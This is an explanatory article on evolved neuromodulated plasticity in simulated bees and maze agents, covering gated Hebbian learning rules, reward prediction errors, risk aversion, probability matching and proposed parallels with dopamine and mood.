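# Evolved neuromodulated plasticity and its likeness to dopamine and mood

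## What are neuromodulated plasticity and affective modulation?

Neuromodulated plasticity is a kind of learning in which a signal from elsewhere in a neural network controls whether the connection between two neurons changes, by how much, and in which direction. It occurs in brains, and since the early 2000s researchers have also evolved it in simulated agents that forage or run mazes for rewards whose locations change during the agents' lives. Affective modulation is the influence of positive or negative states, such as a good mood or fear, on what an animal learns, notices and chooses. Some brain chemicals, including dopamine and serotonin, are involved in both. This overlap is why people have asked whether an evolved agent's learning signals resemble dopamine, or even mood.

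### Small networks and two timescales

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, and the connections between them. Each neuron has a number called its activity, and each connection has a number called its weight, which sets how strongly one neuron affects the next. To calculate a neuron's activity, the program multiplies the activity of each neuron feeding into it by the weight of the connection, adds the results, and passes the total through a function that keeps it within bounds. *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios* (Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues, 2008) used the function tanh(a/2), where a is the total, so activities always lie between −1 and 1. For example, if two neurons with activities 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 2 and −1, the total is 1.5 and the third neuron's activity is about 0.64.

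The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. The maze-running agents of Soltoggio and colleagues have four inputs, which signal a turning point, the end of the maze, the home position, and the amount of reward just collected. A single output steers the agent. It turns left when the output is below −1/3, right when it is above 1/3, and otherwise goes straight.

Such a network changes slowly through evolution and much faster through learning. In neuroevolution, the experimenter starts with a population of random genomes, each a coded description of a network, builds the networks, and lets each agent live out its life. The agent's fitness is usually the total reward it collects. Fitter agents leave more copies of their genomes, random mutations alter the copies, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of generations. Learning changes the network's weights during a single life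 without changing the genome. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, the earliest of the main experiments, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) evolved simulated bumblebees with 28 genes. Fifteen describe the bee's brain at birth, and thirteen describe how that brain will learn. A bee's offspring inherit only its genes, not the weights it learned.

Evolution alone can produce good behaviour if the environment doesn't change. In *Born to Learn*, a review of the field, Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017) explain that facts that stay constant across generations can gradually move into the genome until agents are born knowing them, but no genome can store facts that change, such as where the food is today. Niv and colleagues make a similar point about real bees. Weather, season and competitors all affect which flowers hold nectar, so a bee cannot inherit knowledge of the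 particular field it will visit.

The simpler maze of Soltoggio and colleagues is shaped like a T, with a reward of 1.0 at the end of one arm and 0.2 at the end of the other. The agent makes 100 trips, and the rewards switch places about halfway through its life. An agent born to always turn left collects roughly 60, because it finds the large reward on about half its trips. The best achievable average is 98.8, because even a perfect learner sometimes gets the small reward while locating the large one, at the start and again after the switch. Further selection cannot produce a better fixed turn, because the arm that first holds the large reward varies at random from one life to the next.

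A network with fixed weights can still adapt if its connections run in loops, because a neuron can then hold its activity from one moment to the next and work as a switch. *Born to Learn* cites robot experiments from the early 2000s in which these networks did about as well as networks with changeable weights. In the maze experiments, however, networks of this kind were harder to evolve.

### The learning rule

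A network can instead store the changeable fact in its weights. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at its two ends are active together. In the simplest version, the connection's weight changes by a small constant times the activity of the sending neuron (pre) times the activity of the receiving neuron (post).

A Hebbian rule that runs all the time has an obvious weakness. Neurons are active together while the agent plods along an empty corridor, too, and there is nothing there worth learning. Worse, new changes can overwrite old ones, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The remedy in the main experiments is a gate, a third factor that multiplies the whole change:

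change in weight = m × η × (A·pre·post + B·pre + C·post + D)

The terms in the bracket determine which patterns of activity affect the weight. A scales Hebb's term, the joint activity of both neurons. B scales the sending neuron's activity alone, and C scales the receiving neuron's. D is a constant, so it can change a weight even when both neurons are silent. The learning rate η scales the whole sum. Evolution sets these five numbers through the genome, and they stay fixed for life, whereas pre, post and m vary from moment to moment with experience.

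The gate is m. Take pre = 1, post = 0.5, A = 1, B = C = D = 0 and η = 0.1. The bracket equals 0.5, and multiplying by η gives 0.05. What happens next depends entirely on m:

| Gate m | Change in weight | A weight of 0.40 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| −1 | −0.05 | 0.35 |

When the gate m is 0, the connection keeps its strength no matter how often the two neurons fire together. When m is 1, firing together strengthens the connection, as Hebb proposed, and when m is −1, the same activity weakens it. The D term lets the modulatory signal change the weight even when neither neuron is active. For example, if pre and post are 0, D is 0.2 and m is 1, the weight still rises by 0.02.

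The meaning of the gate's sign depends on the rest of the rule and on the behaviour that the weight controls, so a positive m does not always signal good news or a negative m bad news. Soltoggio and colleagues let η evolve between −100 and 100 and A to D between −1 and 1, and a negative η or A reverses the gate's effect. One successful maze network evolved η = −94.6 and C = −0.38, with the other three coefficients at zero, so the Hebbian term dropped out and the two minus signs cancelled.

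The main experiments also differ in the values m can take. In Niv and colleagues' bees, m is in effect either 0 or 1. Genes can make learning in one part of the network depend on activity in another, for instance on the neuron that responds to nectar, and if that neuron is silent the weights don't change. Soltoggio, Dürr and colleagues (2007), in *Evolving Neuromodulatory Topologies for Reinforcement Learning-like Problems*, replaced this switch with modulatory neurons, whose output affects how other neurons learn but doesn't add to their activity. Each produces a value between 0 and 1, and a built-in bias keeps it low unless something excites the neuron. In the 2008 maze networks, each neuron adds up the modulatory signals that reach it and passes the sum through tanh(x/2), so m can take any value between −1 and 1. This m applies to the connections coming into that neuron from ordinary neurons.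 All the connections in one of these networks share the same η and A to D, so it is mainly differences in m that let one neuron's inputs learn while its neighbour's stay fixed.

The source of m matters as much as its range. Many engineers use reward as the gate. In *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026), for example, reward multiplies the Hebbian change. *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026) uses reward minus its running average, together with a decaying trace of recent activity so that a late reward can act on earlier events. Both systems combine evolution with learning within a lifetime, but people chose the modulating signal. In the 2007 and 2008 networks, reward is only one of several inputs. According to *Born to Learn*, evolution has to determine both what triggers modulation and which neurons it reaches.

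Later work still uses this general design. In *AutoHebb* (2026), a control network receives an external feedback signal and activity from the main network, and outputs a single number, m, which gates Hebbian changes throughout. The feedback signal is again separate from the gate, and the control network can convert the feedback into the gate's value in ways nobody specified.

### Neuromodulators in brains

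Biological neuromodulation is more complicated than the artificial version. Neuromodulators are substances, such as dopamine, serotonin, norepinephrine and acetylcholine, that alter how neurons respond and how their connections change. A few specialised clusters of cells release much of the supply through fibres that spread widely over the brain, though some release is local. The effect on a neuron depends on its receptors, surface molecules that respond to particular substances, and even neighbouring neurons can have different mixtures of receptors. Effects last from milliseconds to hours.

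Biological neuromodulators differ from the artificial gate in two ways. They change the activity of neurons as well as their plasticity, by making neurons easier or harder to excite, whereas the modulatory neurons above affect only plasticity. Soltoggio and colleagues also cite evidence that connections strengthened in the presence of a modulator last substantially longer than connections strengthened without it. In their own model, m alters the size and direction of a change but does not affect how long it lasts. The model takes the idea of a third factor from biology and omits most of the chemistry, which is reasonable for a model of learning but limits what one can infer from it about brains.

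### Affect, emotion, mood and valence

Affect is the general term for states with a positive or negative character, and that character is called valence. *The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry* gives the usual definition of valence as the attractiveness or averseness of an event, object or situation. Emotions and moods are both forms of affect. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues, 2026) describes an emotion as a passing response to something important to the individual that changes behaviour, physiology, thinking and experience together. A mood is weaker and more diffuse, lasts longer, and has no particular object. It builds up from recent emotional episodes. For example, fright at a bear on the path is an emotion, while general jumpiness after a bad week is a mood.

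These terms have no settled definitions. The review *Towards a comparative science of emotion* mentions a survey of 92 definitions of emotion and nine sceptical remarks about defining it at all. According to the review, most researchers who study humans accept some version of the view that emotion has five components that change together only loosely: feeling, cognition, readiness to act, outward expression and bodily physiology.

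Feelings are hard to study in animals because animals cannot report them. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, therefore define affective states in terms of reward and punishment. A reward is anything an animal will work to get, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid. Rewards, the absence of punishers, and signs of either induce positive affect, while punishers, the absence of rewards, and signs of either induce negative affect. Single events produce short emotion-like states, and events accumulate to produce longer mood-like ones. Experimenters can test every part of this definition without knowing whether the animal feels anything.

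What a state does is thus a separate question from what, if anything, it feels like. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* defines affect functionally, as valenced states that influence motivation, learning and action, without assuming that anyone consciously feels them. Baciadonna and colleagues defend the separation by comparing it with research on vision and memory, where scientists worked out mechanisms before turning to subjective experience. They add that stimuli too faint or brief to notice can trigger emotions in people. One critic of this approach, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, whose position Paul and Mendl summarise, prefers to speak of "survival circuits" in animals because, in his view, these circuits resemble human emotions but are not the same thing.

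Experimenters can observe affective modulation, in the functional sense. In a typical test that Baciadonna and colleagues describe, a bee learns that green on the right means sugar and blue on the left means none, and is then shown a colour in between. It approaches this ambiguous colour quickly if it has just had an unexpected, rich drop of sugar, and hesitates if it has just been through something stressful. Neither experience had anything to do with the in-between colour, yet each altered the bee's response to it. This spillover is a large part of why researchers think of mood.

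### Where the parallel came from

The neuroscientist Jean-Marc Fellous did much to link neuromodulation to emotion. Fellous (2004) begins *From Human Emotions to Robot Emotions* by noting that nobody has found an emotion centre in the brain. The amygdala matters a great deal for fear, but so do other regions, and all of them have other functions too, so no lesion would remove fear and leave everything else intact. Fellous proposes looking for emotions in patterns of neuromodulation across the whole brain, meaning which receptors are active, where and when. In this account, fear is a pattern that the brain tends to enter and stay in for a while.

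One argument for the proposal is that emotions and neuromodulation have similar timescales. Emotions outlast the events that cause them, from a few seconds for a fright to hours or days for a mood. Electrical activity in neurons lasts milliseconds, whereas neuromodulatory effects can persist for hours and possibly days. Another argument is that Prozac, which acts on serotonin, changes people's emotional state, as one would expect if that state is partly a pattern of modulation. Neither argument is conclusive, since a chemical can support a state without being part of it. Fellous presents the account as an addition to theories based on neural activity rather than a refutation of them.

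The argument that extends to robots is based on function. Fellous suggests that a main function of emotion is to communicate simple information with a large effect. A scream conveys almost nothing about the danger, but everyone who hears it reacts. A burst of norepinephrine similarly carries little detail but changes how whole brain regions operate. Arbib and Fellous (2004), in *Emotions*, develop the idea by distinguishing emotion as outward expression, such as a robot's smile, from emotion as a way of organising behaviour, including the selection of actions, attention and learning. Only the second needs anything like neuromodulation. They suggest that the counterpart of neuromodulation in a robot might be large-scale broadcast signals with specific local effects on their targets, and that some of these effects could produce states analogous to emotional ones. They leave feelings out because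 they have no criterion for saying that a robot has any, and they want a definition that does not depend on a system's material or evolutionary history.

A modulatory neuron that gates learning in many places at once fits that description rather well. But neither paper discusses the bees that Niv and colleagues had evolved two years earlier, and the bee and maze researchers drew on the biology of learning, including dopamine, rather than on theories of emotion. The robot proposal was also tentative, and Fellous, who disclaims any expertise in robotics, calls it "admittedly vague". It also involved more than gating plasticity. In Fellous's theory, a state of modulation has as many dimensions as there are receptor types and affects everything from motor control to planning, while m is one number per neuron and affects only the rate and direction of learning.

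## How did simulated bees evolve learning that depends on reward?

In experiments that the ecologist Leslie Real published in 1991, bumblebees foraged among artificial blue and yellow flowers. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of sugar solution. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest were empty, so the two colours held the same amount on average, yet about 85% of the bees' visits went to blue. When Real swapped the contents, the bees switched to yellow within one to three visits. The simulated bees of Niv and colleagues also relearn quickly and prefer flowers with a constant amount of nectar, although the experimenters selected them only for how much nectar they collected.

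### The hand-built bee

Niv and colleagues generalised a model that the neuroscientist Read Montague and three colleagues had built by hand in 1995. Montague's group based the model on VUMmx1, a neuron with branches throughout the honeybee brain. VUMmx1 becomes active when the bee tastes sugar. It also responds to signs that sugar is coming, but not to sugar that the bee expected.

Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski described a simpler version of the model in an earlier paper, *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*. A unit called P receives signals from three other units, one each for blue, yellow and nectar. The weights from the colour units to P represent the nectar the bee expects from each colour. P responds to changes in its input, so when the bee stops seeing blue and starts tasting nectar, P's output equals the nectar received minus the nectar expected,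 which is a prediction error. The weight for blue then changes by a fixed fraction of that error, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.9, the model bees made 83% of their visits to blue while blue was the constant colour and 20% after the reversal, compared with 85% and 23% for Real's bees. A learning rate of 0.1 matched Real's bees less well.

Montague and colleagues allowed learning only at landing in their model, because honeybees learn a flower's colour only in the last few seconds before they land on it. They also passed the nectar signal through a curve that flattens out, so that 6 microlitres counted for less than three times as much as 2. The curve by itself favours flowers with a constant yield, since it makes a one-in-three chance of 6 microlitres worth less than a certain 2.

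Niv and colleagues objected that the hand-written learning rule was arbitrary and that nobody had shown it to be good. They removed the curve, turned the rule's coefficients and the restriction on when learning happens into genes, and let selection set them.

### What the genes could change

A simulated bee starts each trial 8 or 9 units above a field of 60 × 60 blue and yellow squares. It descends one unit at a time, and at each step it either keeps its heading or turns in a random direction. The trial ends when it lands and consumes any nectar there. Its life lasts 100 trials.

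Three groups of inputs, or modules, feed P. The colour module gives the share of the bee's view that is blue, yellow or neutral ground. The colour-change module gives the change in each share since the last step. The reward input gives the amount of nectar, and is zero during flight. P's output, the weighted total of these inputs, sets the chance of turning:

probability of turning = 1 / (1 + exp(s·P + b))

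Both s and b are evolved numbers. With s = 25 and b = 0.1, for example, a bee turns with a probability of about 7% when P's output is 0.1 and about 92% when it is −0.1. A bee therefore tends to keep its heading while a colour with a high weight is taking up more of its view, and to turn when that colour is taking up less.

The 28 genes divide as follows:

| What the genes set | Number of genes | Type |
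|---|---|---|
| Whether each connection to P exists | 7 | on/off |
| Starting weights of the colour and colour-change connections | 6 | number |
| The turning rule (s and b) | 2 | number |
| A, B, C and D for each of the two visual modules | 8 | number |
| Learning rate η | 1 | number |
| Whether learning in a visual module requires activity in another module | 4 | on/off |

The last four genes are the possible gates on learning. Learning in each visual module can depend on the other visual module, the reward input, both or neither. Evolution selected from gates that the experimenters had specified, whereas in later experiments it could add modulatory neurons.

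Each run began with 100 random genomes. The bees foraged alone, and a bee's fitness was its average nectar per trial. The program then drew 50 pairs of parents, favouring the fitter bees, and gave each pair two offspring with mixed and slightly mutated genes. On/off genes mutated less often than the others because flipping one is a much bigger change than changing a number by up to 0.1. Each run lasted 500 generations.

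In each generation, one randomly chosen colour held 0.7 microlitres in every flower. The other held 1 microlitre in a fifth of its flowers and nothing in the rest, an average of 0.2. The colours swapped roles once in each bee's life, on a random trial in the second or third quarter of that life. A bee that landed on flowers at random would average 0.45 microlitres per trial, and only a bee that learned could get much closer to 0.7.

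### Why half the runs failed

Five of the ten runs evolved bees whose choices depended on reward. In those runs, fitness rose in two jumps. The first came when the bees evolved a negative weight from the neutral-ground input, which discouraged them from landing on bare ground. The unsuccessful runs made only this first jump. The second came when eight genes for the network's structure and dependencies evolved the values needed at almost the same time.

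The five successful runs ended with the same design, which has only four of the seven possible connections to P: neutral ground, blue change, yellow change and reward. Plasticity in the colour-change module depends on the reward input.

Bees that lacked one or two of the eight crucial settings still failed, and the equations show why. Without the reward connection, P's output at landing contains no information about nectar. Without the blue-change connection, the bee has nowhere to store what it learns about blue. Without the dependency on reward, the weights also change during flight, which damages what the bee has learned. For example, suppose that η is 0.8, A is −1, the other coefficients are zero and the blue-change weight is 0.5. If blue expands to cover another half of the bee's view in one step, P's output is 0.25, ignoring other inputs. The weight then changes by 0.8 × (−1) × 0.5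 × 0.25 = −0.1, so the bee loses a fifth of its expectation by approaching the flower.

An extra dependency can be just as harmful. The reward input is active only in the landing step, when the model sets the colour inputs to zero. If learning in the colour-change module also required activity in the colour module, the colour-change module would never learn.

Eight on/off genes have 256 possible combinations. Selection could do little to favour partial progress, so a run had to find nearly all of the right combination by chance, which is probably why half the runs never did.

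Niv and colleagues take the result as support for the hand-built bee's architecture, because nothing else in their framework foraged better than chance. This support is limited, because they had designed the framework around that architecture. In a 2001 conference paper on the same experiment, they acknowledge having no proof that the evolved rules are optimal and rely instead on the agreement between runs.

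### What happens at landing

Just before a bee lands on a blue flower, blue fills its view, so the share of blue is 1. In the landing step the share drops to 0. The blue-change input is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and the other visual inputs are zero. If R is the nectar received and W is the blue-change weight, P's output is

P = R + (−1)·W = R − W

In the learning rule, pre is therefore −1 and post is R − W, which gives

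change in W = η × [(C − A)·(R − W) + (D − B)]

When C − A is 1 and D equals B, this reduces to η × (R − W), the rule of the hand-built bee. W moves towards the amount of nectar received, so it comes to represent the amount expected, and P's output at landing becomes a prediction error. Because the inputs measure change, the disappearance of a colour enters P with a minus sign, which produces the subtraction without a separate part of the network.

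The incoming signal in the landing step is negative, so A must also be negative for a better-than-expected reward to raise the weight. A evolved to be negative in all five successful runs, with averages ranging from −1.0 to −1.7.

The evolved learning rates were high, around 0.8, which explains why the bees responded quickly to a reversal. If a bee expects a reward of 0.7 from a blue flower and finds it empty, its expectation drops to 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.14. One or two empty blue flowers are enough to make it switch to yellow.

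The remaining coefficients gave the bees different foraging styles. At each landing, the weight of the colour the bee did not choose changes by η × [C·(R − W) + D], where W is the weight of the chosen colour. C sets how much the surprise, R − W, affects the unchosen colour's weight, while D raises or lowers that weight by a fixed amount at each landing. One bee that explored a lot had D = 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.8, its expectation from the unchosen colour would rise by 0.2 per landing even when nothing surprising happened, so it would soon try that colour again. A bee that stuck to the better colour had D = −0.04.

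### The error and the gate are separate

The prediction error in these bees is the output of neuron P, which also steers the flight. A separate gate determines when weights may change, and it does not vary with how good a flower is. Niv and colleagues describe the gate as open when the reward neuron fires. But their bees also learn from empty flowers, so it must in effect open whenever a bee lands and tastes, whether or not there is nectar.

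The bee loses nothing in this task by learning only when it lands. It can see which colour lies ahead, and its weights already give a prediction for any mixture of colours, so it has nothing new to learn before landing. In many other tasks, an agent has to learn at every step because the outcome depends on a long chain of actions and early steps give only a weak hint of it.

In *Predictive Hebbian Learning* (1995), Sejnowski, Dayan and Montague distinguish two jobs a neuromodulator might do. It could act as a "print now" command that merely permits learning, or it could carry a prediction error, which they consider computationally more powerful. In the evolved bee, the gate acts as a "print now" command and P produces the error. Niv and colleagues compare P's output with the firing of dopamine neurons and the gate with dopamine's control over plasticity, so one biological signal corresponds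 to two parts of the bee. Evolution selected the gate from a short list, but the experimenters supplied P and the change-sensitive inputs that let it compute an error.

### Risk aversion that nobody selected for

Niv and colleagues took 40 bees from the last generation of each successful run and put all 200 in a new field. Every flower of one colour held 0.5 microlitres of nectar, while half the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre and the rest held none. Both colours gave the same amount of nectar on average, yet the bees clearly favoured the constant one. Economists usually explain risk aversion by supposing that each extra unit of reward is worth less than the one before, as in the hand-built bee's nectar curve. That explanation does not apply to the evolved bees, because nectar enters P in direct proportion to its amount.

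The cause is that learning affects which flowers the bee samples next. Suppose the learning rate is 0.8 and the bee expects 0.5 from both colours. One empty visit to the variable colour lowers that expectation to 0.5 + 0.8 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.1. The bee still expects 0.5 from the constant colour, so it goes there, and as long as it does, nothing corrects the 0.1. A full flower would instead have raised the expectation to 0.9. But the bee would then keep visiting the variable colour until it met an empty flower, which would lower the expectation to 0.18, so its underestimates last much longer than its overestimates.

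The effect can be large. Imagine a bee that chooses the variable colour with probability 0.9 when it expects more than 0.5 from it, and with probability 0.1 when it expects less. After a full flower, its next visit to the variable colour comes 1.1 choices later on average. After an empty flower, it comes 10 choices later. Since full and empty flowers are equally common, the average is about 5.6 choices, and the variable colour gets roughly 18% of the visits instead of half. (The two probabilities are invented for the example. They are not measurements from the evolved bees.)

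Niv and colleagues turned this reasoning into a proof. Let p be the probability of choosing the variable flower given its current weight. The average wait until the next variable visit is then 1/p, and the variable flower's long-run share of visits is 1 / E[1/p], where E is the average over the weight's fluctuations. The proof assumes that the wait is a convex function of the weight, meaning that a fall in the weight lengthens the wait by more than an equal rise shortens it. Fluctuations therefore increase the average wait, so the variable flower gets less than half the visits at any learning rate above zero. Its share shrinks as the learning rate rises because faster learning makes the weight fluctuate more.

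The assumption is fairly mild, and the choice rule in the earlier paper by Montague and colleagues satisfies it. But the proof covers a simplified learning rule with only the error term, and it requires one of the flowers to be constant. For two variable flowers with the same average, the evidence comes from simulation.

The bees might instead have inherited a preference for constancy, because the constant colour had also been the richer one during evolution. Niv and colleagues therefore evolved new populations in a field where both colours were constant, one yielding 0.8 and the other 0.3, with a reversal as before. Bees from five successful runs then encountered variable flowers, which neither they nor their ancestors had met, and they too preferred the constant colour. This is good evidence that the preference is a by-product of selection for fast learning.

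Niv and colleagues attribute the bias to the bees' short memory, but later work suggests that short memory is not essential. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied ε-greedy, a standard algorithm that usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. It averages all past rewards, not just recent ones. They proved that the probability of choosing a constant option approaches 1 when the other options vary symmetrically around the same average value and random exploration fades slowly enough. The algorithm samples an option less after bad luck, as the bees do, and so keeps estimates that are too low.

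Haupt and Narayanan also found two ways to remove the bias. One gives more weight to rewards from options that the algorithm was unlikely to choose, and the other adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried. Risk aversion therefore comes from the particular kind of learning that the bees evolved, not from learning from reward in general. An evolved D above zero works a little like the bonus, since it raises the reward the bee expects from the colour it has been neglecting.

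It is unclear whether real animals avoid risk for this reason. Niv later worked on an experiment in which people learned the values of stimuli with equal average payoffs but different variability. According to the review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises fitted their choices better than a standard learning rule or one with a curved value for reward. The review also reports that the more risk-averse people learned more from bad surprises. The evolved bees, which have a single learning rate, show that risk aversion can arise without a special dislike of risk, but risk aversion in people seems to involve more than the bees' mechanism. Niv and colleagues predict that real bees that learn faster should also avoid risk more, which can be tested.

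### Probability matching

The same 200 bees showed probability matching, another habit that looks irrational. When two options give the same reward with different probabilities, many animals divide their choices roughly in proportion to those probabilities, although always choosing the better option would yield more. If blue gives 1 microlitre with probability 0.8 and yellow gives it with probability 0.4, a bee that visits them in a 2:1 ratio averages about 0.67 microlitres per visit, whereas one that always visits blue averages 0.8.

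The evolved bees came close to matching, both in this field and in one with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. They did so because their high learning rate sends each weight close to 1 after a full flower and close to 0 after an empty one. When both weights are near 1, the poorer colour's weight is more likely to drop, because its flowers are more often empty. When both are near 0, the richer colour's weight is more likely to rise, because its flowers are more often full. The bee thus spends most of its time on the richer colour but never settles there. Matching is often explained by competition, since animals that share food sources can crowd the best one until some do better elsewhere, but Niv and colleagues' bees had never had competitors.

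The simulated bees resemble real bees only approximately. Keasar and colleagues (2002) report that bumblebees, like the simulated bees, do not simply maximise their expected reward. However, the bumblebees chose the richer flower more often than matching predicts, while the simulated bees chose it slightly less often than matching predicts.

### A robot and a harder field

To test whether the evolved learning rule would work outside the simulation, Niv and colleagues used it to control a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot with a camera. The robot moved continuously around a 70 × 35 centimetre arena with coloured flowers along its walls. Blue flowers gave a constant reward of 0.5 for the first ten trials, and yellow flowers did so for the last ten. *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Foraging Bees*, a short version of the study by Niv, Joel and colleagues, includes the sequence of choices.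 The robot chose blue on eight of the first ten trials. After the reversal, it chose blue three more times and then yellow on all seven remaining trials. One sequence of 20 choices is a small sample, but it shows that the rule can work with a noisy camera and continuous movement.

When Niv and colleagues tried to evolve bees in a field where both colours were variable, fitness stayed at the level of random choice even after thousands of generations, and no learning appeared. They suggest that this much uncertainty hid the regularities that selection needed. Bees that had evolved in an easier field readily favoured the richer of two variable colours in the matching tests, so a network of this kind can evidently cope with two variable colours once it has a working rule. Evolution did not discover the rule in the harder field, probably because a bee with the right genes gained too small and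 unreliable an advantage over its rivals.

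## What did evolution do with modulatory neurons it could add or delete?

In Niv and colleagues' bees, mutation could switch connections on or off, but every network had a single neuron, called P, and the same inputs. Soltoggio and colleagues objected in 2007 that such hand-designed wiring was guesswork, because neuroscientists could not yet map the brain's modulatory circuits precisely enough to copy them. They instead let mutation add, duplicate, rewire or delete modulatory neurons, and selection kept the networks that collected more nectar. If modulation helps agents learn, modulatory neurons should become established without anyone designing them in.

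### Genomes that can grow and shrink

The bee's genome is a string of letters. One short sequence marks the start of a standard neuron, which excites or inhibits others, and another marks the start of a modulatory neuron. The letters after each marker encode the neuron's input and output ends. The program wires the network by comparing each neuron's output letters with every neuron's input letters. A closer match gives a stronger connection, and a poor match gives none. A mutation that copies a stretch of letters can therefore duplicate a neuron along with its connections.

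In their 2008 maze experiments, Soltoggio and colleagues used a table of numbers as the genome, with a row and a column for each neuron. In each generation, a genome had a 4% chance of gaining a new neuron, which was equally likely to be standard or modulatory. It also had a 2% chance of duplicating a neuron and a 6% chance of losing one, so additions and deletions roughly balanced. Evolution began with one neuron of each kind and random connections.

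Many of the numbers in a genome had no effect. Each number g lay between −1 and 1 and produced a weight of 10g³, but the program set any weight smaller than 0.1 to zero. A g of 0.5 gives a weight of 1.25, while a g of 0.2 gives 0.08 and so no connection. Soltoggio (2008), in *Evolutionary and Computational Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity*, a doctoral thesis that covers both studies, points out that whole groups of neurons can build up in a genome without being connected to the output. A small mutation may later connect them. A modulatory neuron in a genome may therefore be doing nothing.

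Selection in the maze experiments was local. The program arranged the population in a line, divided it into groups of five and replaced four members of each group with copies of the best one. A successful genome could spread only to its neighbours in each generation, so unusual designs had time to improve before fitter ones displaced them.

### Two totals in every neuron

Every neuron in the maze networks has two weighted totals, one for signals from the inputs and standard neurons and one for signals from modulatory neurons. The standard total, a, determines the neuron's activity, tanh(a/2). The modulatory total, x, determines the gate m in the learning rule, tanh(x/2). Suppose a neuron receives a standard signal of 0.8 through a weight of 2 and a modulatory signal of 0.5 through a weight of −4. Its standard total is 1.6, so its activity is tanh(0.8), or about 0.66. Its modulatory total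 is −2, so its gate is tanh(−1), or about −0.76. This gate reverses the change that the learning rule would otherwise make and reduces its size by about a quarter.

The table shows what different modulatory totals do to a weight change that would be 0.05 with the gate fully open:

| Modulatory total x | Gate tanh(x/2) | Actual change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.96 | −0.048 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
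| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.048 |

The gate is about half of x for small totals and levels off for large ones. Modulatory neurons therefore cannot make the change larger than the size the learning rule sets, however many of them converge on a target. Modulatory neurons also have both totals, so one can control how another learns.

The 2007 bees used a simpler version without the tanh, in which the modulatory total multiplied the weight change directly. A connection in those bees stayed fixed for life unless a modulatory neuron fed into the neuron at its receiving end. According to Soltoggio, the maze networks instead added a constant 1 to each modulatory total by default, although the published equations omit it. A neuron that receives no modulatory signal therefore still learns, with a gate of 0.46. A modulatory signal of −1 stops the learning, and a stronger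 negative signal reverses it. The default makes the comparison cleaner because networks don't need to evolve modulatory neurons merely to get some plasticity.

### Bees in three kinds of field

The bees of 2007 had a harder life than their predecessors. Each made 300 flights, about a hundred in each of three fields:

| Field | Richer colour | Poorer colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always 0.8 | always 0.3 |
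| 2 | always 0.7 | 1.0 in a fifth of flowers, otherwise 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 in three quarters of flowers, otherwise 0 | 0.8 in three quarters of flowers, otherwise 0 |

The colours swapped roles about halfway through each field, and half the time they also swapped when the field changed. A fixed standard for a good flower would fail, because 0.8 microlitres was the best reward available in the first field but came from the worse colour in the third. The rewards from both colours also varied in the third field, a kind of problem that Niv and colleagues had been unable to solve.

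Soltoggio and colleagues gave the bees a new input that equals 1 at landing and 0 in flight. The reward input is 0 both in flight and on an empty flower, so the landing input helps distinguish the two. They also included the colour-change inputs from the earlier model, which evolution could leave unused.

Each of the 50 evolutionary runs had 100 bees per generation and lasted 4,000 generations. A bee that always landed on flowers but chose them at random would collect about 190 microlitres in its life, and one that always chose the richer colour would average 270. Learning evolved in 45 of the 50 runs, usually with a sudden jump in fitness past 190.

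For comparison, they ran evolution 20 times with all weights fixed for life and 20 times with the gate held at 1, so every connection learned all the time. Only two of these 40 runs produced any learning, both with fixed weights. Their bees adapted in one of the two easier fields but failed in the third.

The difference is large, but the searches compared all used this genome and these settings. The result does not show that the task requires a gate, and Soltoggio later evolved bees that solved it with ungated plasticity.

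The evolved bees could stay with a colour after finding an empty flower. In one recorded life, a bee kept visiting its chosen colour in the third field despite occasional empty flowers. It left the richer colour after three empty flowers in a row, and went back almost at once. Niv and colleagues' fast learners could switch after one or two.

A bee also coped with a kind of field it had not evolved in. Full flowers of both colours held the same amount of nectar, but three quarters of one colour were full and a quarter of the other. The bee came to prefer the colour that was more often full, both when full flowers held 0.8 microlitres and when they held 0.3. These results come from single recorded lives, so they show that an evolved bee could do this but not how reliably.

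### A signal that peaks at landing

The successful networks were very small. The best five from each successful run, 225 in all, averaged 1.11 modulatory neurons and 1.13 standard neurons. Most must therefore have had just one of each, with the standard neuron serving as the output. In a network that small, modulation is mainly useful for controlling when the output neuron's connections change, and can do little to select which part of the network learns.

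Soltoggio and colleagues recorded the only modulatory neuron of one successful bee during its life. Its signal had three levels:

- At landing it rose to its maximum, so the weights changed fastest at the moment when information about reward arrived.
- In flight over the flowers it stayed low but above zero, and the colour weights slowly decayed. The researchers interpret this as an expectation that fades when no reward comes.
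- When the bee saw the grey ground outside the field, the signal dropped to zero and learning stopped.

The grey ground gives no reward in any generation, so evolution could build that fact into the wiring. In the recorded bee, grey inhibits the modulatory neuron with a weight of −0.37, while blue and yellow each excite it with a weight of 0.60. The landing signal excites it much more strongly, with a weight of 1.95.

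In about three quarters of the 225 networks, the landing signal excited both the modulatory and the standard neurons, while the reward input inhibited them. The modulatory neurons gate learning, and because landing excites them, the bee can learn from empty flowers as well as full ones, as it needs to. If reward itself were the gate, as in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, the gate would be zero at an empty flower and the bee would learn nothing there. That 2026 paper reports that reward alone is a sufficient gate for its tasks, which involve continuous control of movement, so its method avoids having to evolve modulatory circuits.

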